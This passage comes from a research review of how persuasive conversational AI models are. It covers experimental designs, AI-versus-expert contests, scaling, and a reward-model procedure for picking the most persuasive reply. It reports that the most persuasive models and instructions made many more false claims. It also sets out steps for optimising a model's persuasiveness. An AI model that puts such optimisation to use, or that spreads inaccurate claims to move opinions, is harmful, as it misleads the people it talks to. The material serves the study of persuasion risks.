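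*Just the facts* avoided this problem by assigning instructions at random for a whole conversation. The version without facts reduced conspiracy beliefs by 7.17 points less than the standard version. This is good evidence of the instruction's overall effect, but it doesn't show whether the facts mattered most in the opening message or in response to an objection. A whole-conversation instruction can also change several things at once. In *Just the facts*, for example, the model instructed to be concise wrote about half as many words (588 against 1,226) and made about a third fewer claims.

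Health researchers study single choices with micro-randomised trials, which they use to develop phone apps that prompt people many times over weeks or months. An app might randomise, several times a day, whether it suggests a short walk. The researchers would then compare step counts over the next half-hour with and without the suggestion. Each participant provides many comparisons, and the average difference is the effect of a single suggestion.

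The right time to randomise in a persuasive conversation is just after the person has replied. When the father with the shop raises his worry about delivery vans, the software randomly chooses, with equal probability, whether the model answers his objection or gives the next argument from a list written before the conversation began. The experimenters give both kinds of message the same length and number of checkable claims, so that they differ only in how well they fit his reply. After reading the message, he rates the plan again.

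Let bₜ be the rating after the persuader's message at turn t, and let aₜ be 1 if the coin told the model to answer the objection and 0 if it didn't. Then

effect of answering = average of s(bₜ − bₜ₋₁) when aₜ = 1, minus the same average when aₜ = 0

Suppose the model supports the plan, so s = 1, and the father rates the plan at 40 after the opening message. He raises three objections, the coin lands heads, tails, heads, and his ratings go to 43, 44 and 46. The answers moved him 3 and 2 points, an average of 2.5, and the prepared argument moved him 1. The difference of 1.5 points means little for one man, but 1,000 people with three objections each would give 3,000 tosses. If answers moved them by 2.6 points on average and prepared arguments by 1.4, the estimated effect would be 1.2 points. If the shift after one message had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval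 would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, treating the tosses as independent.

This method needs far fewer people than the yoked comparison because each person supplies several observations, but it measures something narrower. The 1.2 points are the immediate gain from answering one objection in a conversation where the model answers about half of them. Multiplying by three would not give the value of answering all three, since a second good answer may add less than the first, and some of the gain may fade before the end. To check for fading, the researchers could compare the final opinions of people whose coin landed heads at a given turn with those of people whose coin landed tails. With only 500 people on each side and a standard deviation of 20 points, that comparison has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, too wide to detect a lasting effect of 1.2.

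The software should toss the coin only when the reply contains an objection, because a reply like "OK, I see" leaves nothing to answer. Someone should also check that the model followed the instruction. If the father has just asked about vans, he may find a new argument evasive, which is a milder form of the problem with yoked messages. Opening both kinds of message with the same short acknowledgement would help.

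The design could also test whether the effect of answering an objection depends on the person's reply. An answer might matter a lot when the objection is specific and hardly at all when it is vague. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict belief change at each turn. Randomly assigning tactics would show whether a tactic caused the change, which prediction alone can't establish.

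### When people argue back less

An adaptive persuader depends on people revealing what they object to. They may do this less when they think they are talking to a machine, according to *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). It summarizes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published the same year in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies for both groups and argued against each person's initial position, so the comparison isolates the effect of what people believed about their partner.

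Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Their messages contained less explicit disagreement, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino proposes that they argued less because people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

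Three further results support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner, and when they sent people a one-way message. If the AI label only made arguments more credible, the advantage should have survived in the one-way version. The summary gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of the persuasion could be due to people arguing less.

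Other studies of the AI label have produced conflicting results. Tormala and Lu, in research described by Stanford University (2025), found that people were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That mechanism doesn't require a conversation. By contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. Boissin and colleagues introduced the model to some people as a human expert and found no significant difference.

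This conflict may come partly from who the supposed human was. People may think an expert is about as unlikely to change their mind as a chatbot, so on Tomaino's account the two labels would work equally well. Trust also matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who received the stronger of two treatments about the model's political bias rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive.

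These results also make the traces from PersuasionTrace harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what their participants knew. In describing recruitment, they write that people learned beforehand that they would talk to an AI. But the on-screen instructions called the partner "another participant", and in the ethics statement they write that people were told after the experiment. If Tomaino is right, people's replies, and perhaps the shape of their traces, would depend on whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

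A target who argues less resists less, but also reveals less that the persuader can use to adapt. In the earlier toy calculation, a persuader who learned each person's worry moved people 9 points on average and one who guessed moved them 5, so adaptation added 4. Suppose that everyone reveals their worry to a persuader they believe is human, but only 40 per cent reveal it to a known AI. The AI would average 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points, and adaptation would add only 1.6. If weaker resistance adds 3 points regardless of what the AI says, its total is 9.6. That is more than the 9 points for the supposed human, even though the AI gains less from adapting.

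The persuader could ask for objections directly, but this might backfire, because people who spell out their reasons may become more attached to them. This could be another reason deep canvassing did poorly in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Turn-by-turn randomisation could measure the trade-off by having the model ask for the person's main objection at some turns and not at others. Researchers would have to check later ratings as well as the next one, since a question that briefly hardens someone's view may still help persuade them a turn later, once the model has answered their objection.

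## Contests between AI and human persuaders

The council in the school street example could also send a volunteer to talk to the mother at the gate. A skilled volunteer would hear that her problem is getting to work and would mention the drop-off bay, much as the model did. Skilled people adapt to replies too, so if a model moves opinions further than they do, it must adapt better or have some other advantage.

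A human benchmark also makes the size of an effect easier to interpret. A campaign can better judge a persuasive effect of 12 points if it knows whether its own volunteers would have achieved 5 or 10 in the same conversations.

### The earlier contests

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against GPT-4 or another participant. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, so only the last two stages called for a response to the opponent. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

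When GPT-4 had six personal facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with GPT-4's side were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, but the confidence interval ran from −16.2 to +77.3 per cent, so it may have had no advantage. People who received the facts did no better than people who didn't.

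The original article concluded that the facts had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but that conclusion depended on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, estimated that the odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the facts than without them, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.07. The facts may still have helped, but the experiment was too small to tell.

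GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, so any advantage it had can't have come from writing more. It did rely more heavily on logic and factual knowledge.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. Quiz takers in the United States answered ten two-option questions while a partner, either Claude or a person, argued for one of the answers, which was sometimes wrong. The 50 most persuasive human partners each received a £10 bonus. The most accurate quiz takers also earned bonuses, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers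 (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than for right ones (88.6 against 85.1 per cent). In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 beat human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. This difference in length may well have contributed more to Claude's lead than its confident vocabulary did. The researchers emphasized vocabulary more because words such as "absolutely" and "completely" were the only feature that clearly accounted for part of the lead, but that part was only about 1.4 points. The estimate for length was 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9.

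Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, while the human persuaders held steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. The rate at which quiz takers followed Claude's advice fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent after they had stayed confident of the right answer despite its arguments. People seem to adapt to a persuader too, at least when they can tell that it is wrong.

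*This House Debates AI* used more skilled opponents. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a win rate of 51.2 per cent across 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters. However, the raters judged the quality of the debating, not whether anyone changed their opinion.

In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Interactive formats did better than non-interactive ones after the analysis adjusted for other factors, such as the model and the topic. But adjusting for several factors at once is hard to do reliably with only twelve results.

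### Four experiments with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested AI against much stronger human competition. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting the data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets.

The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. When a target arrived on the website, software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control chat with GPT-4o. The human persuaders were online during set four-hour windows each day so that the software could pair them with targets as they arrived. Targets didn't know whether their partner was human. The two sides took strict turns, and the median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Targets answered three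 questions about the proposal on scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers.

The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg also led.

The weakest human competitors were 132 random laypeople from an online panel, who earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth. Another 87 laypeople had qualified through a four-round elimination tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers came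 from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could use it to chat with the AI that had beaten them and to read that AI's instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

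AI beat all five groups:

| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans' effects are relative to the active control, so AI's effect relative to the same control was about 13 or 14 points. Every lead was clearly distinguishable from zero. In the first two experiments, AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Targets whose initial agreement was fairly high had less room to move, and AI's lead among them was 3.7 points, compared with 8.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly low.

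Coaching probably helped the debaters a little, by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The drop in AI's lead from 4.6 to 4.1 points is a poor measure of this gain because the earlier lead depends on the analysis. When the researchers estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

No individual persuader clearly beat AI either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average. Each persuader held only about 8 to 25 conversations, depending on their group, which makes individual estimates noisy. The method pulls such estimates towards the group's average, so it could hide an exceptional person. But when the researchers removed that adjustment, fewer persuaders appeared to beat AI than would be expected by chance.

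The fourth experiment measured donations. The canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and 18 of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each target could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, targets gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with Claude. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

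These contests don't show how well the canvassers would do on a doorstep, because everyone had to type to a stranger. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from writing until the target had replied. Even debaters who had done hours of research therefore had to compose each message from scratch while the target waited. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down.

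### Limiting AI to human speed

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore added a constrained version of the AI persuaders in the second experiment.

Delaying the messages was simple. The software drew a waiting time for each one from a distribution centred on the debaters' usual pace. Controlling the length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers solved this by changing the requested length each day:

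requested length = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of the sample, the next request would be for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words from then on would bring the model's overall average down to 51.

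The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the coached debaters' 59 words and 110 seconds. It was about as persuasive as the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, but kept roughly 70 per cent of the unconstrained AI's effect with less than a fifth as many words per message.

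The constraint also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is the main reason persuasiveness fell. The targets' ratings of their partners support this explanation. Ratings of argument strength and of how much the target had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

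The other evidence comes from comparing 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Groups with more claims per conversation had larger persuasive effects, and the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in effects between groups (R² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims were the better predictor.

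The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling covers the same distance. The constrained condition also suggests diminishing returns. At the rate of 0.30 points per claim from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 25 fewer claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual drop was 4.2. If the missing claims account for the whole drop, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points.

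Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether the target thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Does information explain AI's lead?

The constrained condition was randomly assigned, so it is strong evidence that something about the AI's output matters. But the researchers changed the length and speed of the messages together, and the number of claims fell as a result. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply could make people lose interest. It also gives them time to think of counterarguments, whereas a long message that arrives instantly may overwhelm them. To separate the effects of length and speed, experimenters could send long messages slowly and short messages quickly.

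The relationship across the 13 groups is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making more claims causes more persuasion. A persuader who makes more claims may also know more about the subject or answer objections better. With only 13 groups, any other trait that increases from random laypeople to debaters to AI would also predict the effects well.

The debaters' figures suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made four or five afterwards. Constrained AI made about 12 in messages of similar length, yet it did no better. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, it should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval for the observed difference. This calculation is rough, but the researchers' own analysis also hints at a human advantage.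 With constrained AI included, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than AI for the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

The debaters may have chosen better claims, been more likeable or adapted better to what each target said, but the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Human persuaders said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, perhaps in response to how the target was behaving, so the comparison doesn't show that listening is useless.

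The AI's instructions also limit the conclusion. The researchers told every model to lead with information, so it isn't surprising that information seems to account for much of the AI's success. An AI that asked more questions and tailored a few well-chosen points might have a different strength, although telling models to start by drawing out people's views worked poorly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

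Even if information explains AI's whole lead over humans, these experiments can't show how much adaptation contributes to a conversation's effect. The constrained AI, the unconstrained AI and the human persuaders could all read and answer every reply, and none of the experiments had a yoked control.

The constraint may even have reduced adaptation. In 294 words, a model can answer the mother's worry about her shift, address two related problems and add figures on traffic. With only 55 words, it may have to choose between answering her and making a new point. The 6.8-point fall in how well targets felt understood is consistent with this, though people may also feel less understood by anyone who writes short, slow replies.

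Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make a case look strong, or more claims might make a person more likely to come across the argument that matters to them. In the third case, information would partly substitute for adaptation, like the fixed message with all three answers in the earlier toy calculation. An AI could then use its speed to cover many possible worries without working out which one the person has.

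### Several months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the targets again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier (median 10). Among those who came back, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable.

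The researchers argue that such long-lasting effects are hard to explain as people telling experimenters what they want to hear. This argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could reflect either changes of mind that wore off or answers that people never fully meant.

It is also unclear whether AI's effects last longer than humans'. AI's effect fell to 14 per cent of its original size and the human persuaders' effect fell to 5 per cent, but the human figure is very uncertain and could be as high as about a quarter. The researchers also tested donations by giving people from the fourth experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

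## How persuasive power changes with model size and training

The AI persuaders that beat the debaters and canvassers were among the strongest models of 2025 and early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Whether the newer models are also more persuasive depends on what the developers improved. Developers can use more computation for pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They can train a model specifically to persuade. They can use more computation for each reply, for instance by having the model write several drafts and sending only the best. They can also have the same model give more information or talk for more turns. "Scaling" can mean any of these, but they differ in cost and effect.

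Most of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 if people are counted once for each experiment they joined.

### More pre-training compute

Researchers measure pre-training compute in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models on this measure. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations to pre-train, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, roughly 64,000 times as many.

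Developers also put their models through post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and each company does this differently. To hold it constant, the researchers took ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other seven models kept their developers' own post-training. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

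persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Because the scale is logarithmic, b is the gain in points from ten times as much compute.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten open models with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven models with developers' post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among the ten open models, larger models were clearly more persuasive. Qwen1.5-0.5B moved people by 1.2 points and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B by 8.7. Among the developers' own versions, size and persuasiveness were not reliably related. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 with perhaps five times the compute and Grok-3 by 9.1 with perhaps twelve times.

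Differences in post-training probably explain much of this. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as the same size as the March 2025 version, moved people by only 8.6 points. Across all the conditions in which they tested both, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know exactly what changed. A comparison between two versions of Qwen1.5-72B is cleaner because both started from the same pre-trained model. The version with the researchers' post-training moved people by 6.3 points and the one with Alibaba's by 8.7.

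### Extrapolating to larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues used the line for all 17 models to predict the persuasive effect of much larger ones. They estimated the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so the predicted effect is about 12.2 points with ten times the compute and about 13.8 with a hundred times. The hundredfold increase would add 3.18 points, slightly less than the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

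This prediction depends heavily on which models are used to fit the line. With the slope for the ten open models, a hundredfold increase would bring the effect to about 14.3 points. With the slope for developers' models, it would reach only 11.2, and the interval around that slope includes zero.

The relationship may not be a straight line either. Going from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version took about nine times the compute and added 2.7 points, while going from 70B to 405B took about six times the compute and added only 0.75. For the ten open models, a curve predicted held-out results somewhat better than a line did, though the difference could be due to chance. Part of the early rise may come from models becoming able to hold a coherent conversation, which is a one-time improvement.

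The compute figures for closed models are also outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Hackenburg and colleagues' main table lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a table in their supplement lists it at 1.5 × 10²⁶, about four times as many. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is an estimate for GPT-4 multiplied by ten, based on remarks by industry insiders. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, and that most of those released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The 17 models included no version of Claude, so this doesn't change the slope, but it suggests that outside estimates can be badly wrong. Anyone who added Claude to the graph using public estimates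 would probably have put it too far to the right.

Finally, pre-training compute leaves out a growing share of the compute developers use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A future model could therefore be trained much more, and be much more or less persuasive, without using much more pre-training compute.

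### Training a model to persuade

The simplest way to train a model to persuade is to have it imitate successful conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Hackenburg and colleagues predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and facts such as age and party. They picked the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B on 9,270 of them. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One plausible reason is that some people moved further than predicted because they were unusually open-minded or answered carelessly, so the selected conversations may not have been much better than the rest.

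In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on persuasive arguments. Their 835 participants read static messages on ten American political questions. The fine-tuned model changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model without that step. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour arguments that had moved readers more over those that had moved them less, added only 0.03 standard deviations.

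But the comparison model was unusual because it had been trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary arguments may have partly repaired the damage from that training. GPT-4's messages were also no more persuasive than a neutral text in this experiment, which conflicts with most other research and suggests that the set-up was poor at detecting persuasion.

The method that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues was a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Their procedure had five steps:

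1. Record many persuasive conversations with people, along with their opinions before and after. The researchers used 56,283 from their first experiment. (Some other researchers train persuaders against simulated people instead.)
2. Cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
3. Train the reward model, in this case a version of GPT-4o, to predict from each partial conversation how far the person's opinion will have moved by the end.
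4. In a new conversation, have the persuader write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The third experiment used 20.
5. Score each candidate with the reward model, send the one with the highest prediction, and repeat steps 4 and 5 after the target answers.

In the notation used earlier, if c₁ to cₖ are the candidates and R is the reward model's prediction, then

mₜ = the candidate c with the highest R(hₜ, c)

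Suppose the father in the school street example has just said that delivery vans won't be able to reach his shop. The three draft replies are an explanation that vans can still get through outside the half-hour closure, some figures on road accidents, and a question about how many deliveries he gets. If the reward model predicts final shifts of 6, 4 and 5 points respectively, the software sends him only the explanation.

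The researchers also trained the reward model to predict people's next replies, whether they gave the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. They added these tasks to stop the model from memorising its training data, but used only the predicted opinion change to choose which reply the AI sent.

This procedure raised the persuasive effect of the two open models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. The small Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore match a much more expensive model, but would first need thousands of recorded conversations and, in this case, access to GPT-4o to train the reward model.

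The gain was much smaller for closed models. It was −0.08 points in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points on top of a starting effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model's choice among them makes less difference.

The gain from choosing the best candidate reply depends on how much the candidates' effects vary. If their true effects follow a normal distribution and the reward model predicts them perfectly, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average candidate. Choosing it gains about 0.8 points at that turn if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, but less than 0.2 points if the standard deviation is 0.1.

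The same arithmetic suggests a limit on what more computation per reply can achieve. The best of 20 candidates would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average and the best of 100 about 2.5, so going from the original 12 candidates to about 100 would increase the gain by only about half. This calculation is theoretical. None of these experiments varied the number of candidates while keeping everything else the same, or tested whether letting a model reason for longer before each reply makes it more persuasive.

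### Whether the reward model adapts

Choosing replies with a reward model is closed-loop optimisation. The reward model's prediction depends on everything the target has said so far, so the same draft can be selected in one conversation but not in another. One could naturally read the 2.32 points as the value of better adaptation.

They could also come from choosing replies that would work on almost anyone. If the reward model had learned only that clear, well-evidenced replies persuade people, it would pick the clearest, best-evidenced draft every time, whatever the target had said. The procedure would still formally count as closed-loop.

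The extra information explains part of the gain, but perhaps not much. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. At the average rate of 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, although an additional claim may add more when a model makes few of them. The rest could come from answers that fit the person better, but it could just as well come from more relevant facts or better writing.

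Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the gain from selecting messages with a reward model depends on adaptation. They could train a second reward model that sees only the persuader's messages, not the target's replies, and randomly assign people to conversations guided by one model or the other. If both produced the same gain, adapting the selection to the replies would add little. The persuader would still read the replies when writing its drafts, so this would measure only what adaptation adds at the selection stage.

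The results for profile-based personalisation are a slight reason to doubt that tailoring explains much. Half of the conversations used to train the reward model included personal information, such as the person's age, party, initial opinion and reasons for holding it. In new conversations, the researchers randomised whether the reward model received this information. They also tested adding people's initial opinions and reasons to the persuader's instructions, and fine-tuning on personalised conversations. No method gained more than 1 point, and the average gain was the 0.43 points mentioned earlier, from a starting effect of 8.5. But a small gain from using a profile doesn't rule out a large gain from adapting to replies.

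### Getting more information from the same model

Changing a model's instructions costs almost nothing and had one of the largest effects on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave models one of eight sets of instructions. The set that emphasised information told the model to lead with its strongest evidence and concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know. It was 2.29 points more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, with an interval from 1.84 to 2.75. The next best set gained 1.37 points. The information set also told the model to respond to the person's own statements and questions, so the model was still instructed to adapt.

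| Change | Gain (points) | Starting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pre-training compute (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.26 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, closed models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Information instruction | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The amount of information in a conversation can affect persuasion more than the size of the model does. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited AI to human speed and message length in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. In the 2025 experiments, differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasiveness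 between conditions, and 75 per cent among developers' models, though these are only associations. There is even less evidence about the effect of longer conversations, because people chose when to stop.

To estimate the most these methods could achieve together, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the combinations of AI model, training and instructions predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was about 26 points.

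All these gains are immediate. A month after the first experiment, GPT-4o's persuasive effect had fallen to between 36 and 42 per cent of its original size, and its lead over a static message had shrunk from 2.94 points to about 0.1. The reported follow-up covers only GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether the extra persuasion from a larger model or a reward model lasts any longer.

### The cost in accuracy

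Models and methods that persuaded more also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The information instruction considerably reduced the share of accurate claims for the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with the instruction and 78 per cent without it. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning, which didn't make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, models made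 22.5 claims on average and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions.

Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the inaccurate claims, since larger models were more accurate among the ten open models with identical post-training. A likelier explanation is that a model instructed to produce many new facts runs out of those it can state reliably and starts making errors or inventing facts.

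False claims may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuades people. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information also didn't make it significantly more persuasive (the estimate was −0.73 points). But that was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every 40.

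Even if false claims don't persuade better than true ones, they still harm the people who hear them. A parent who hears 20 claims about the school street, six of them false, may understand the plan less well afterwards, whichever way her opinion moves.

### Comparing newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in the United States. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status. In the first experiment, in August 2025, models argued for the immigration policy and against the minimum wage increase. In the second, in November, they argued against whatever view each person already held. The outcome was whether people ended up on the persuader's side, so an effect of 15 means that the share who did was 15 percentage points higher than in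 the control group.

The November results were as follows:

| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model on both topics in both experiments. On the minimum wage in November, it clearly beat Grok (16.7 points against 10.7) but led GPT-5 by only 2.2 points, about the size of the uncertainty. The ranking also depends on the instructions, since GPT-5 did best when the researchers simply told the models to persuade.

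The information instruction that had worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues nearly halved GPT-5's effect here. GPT-4.1's effect had also dropped in August, from 17.1 to 12.7, so this is unlikely to be a fluke. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive can evidently make another less so, perhaps because it replaces something the model does better by default.

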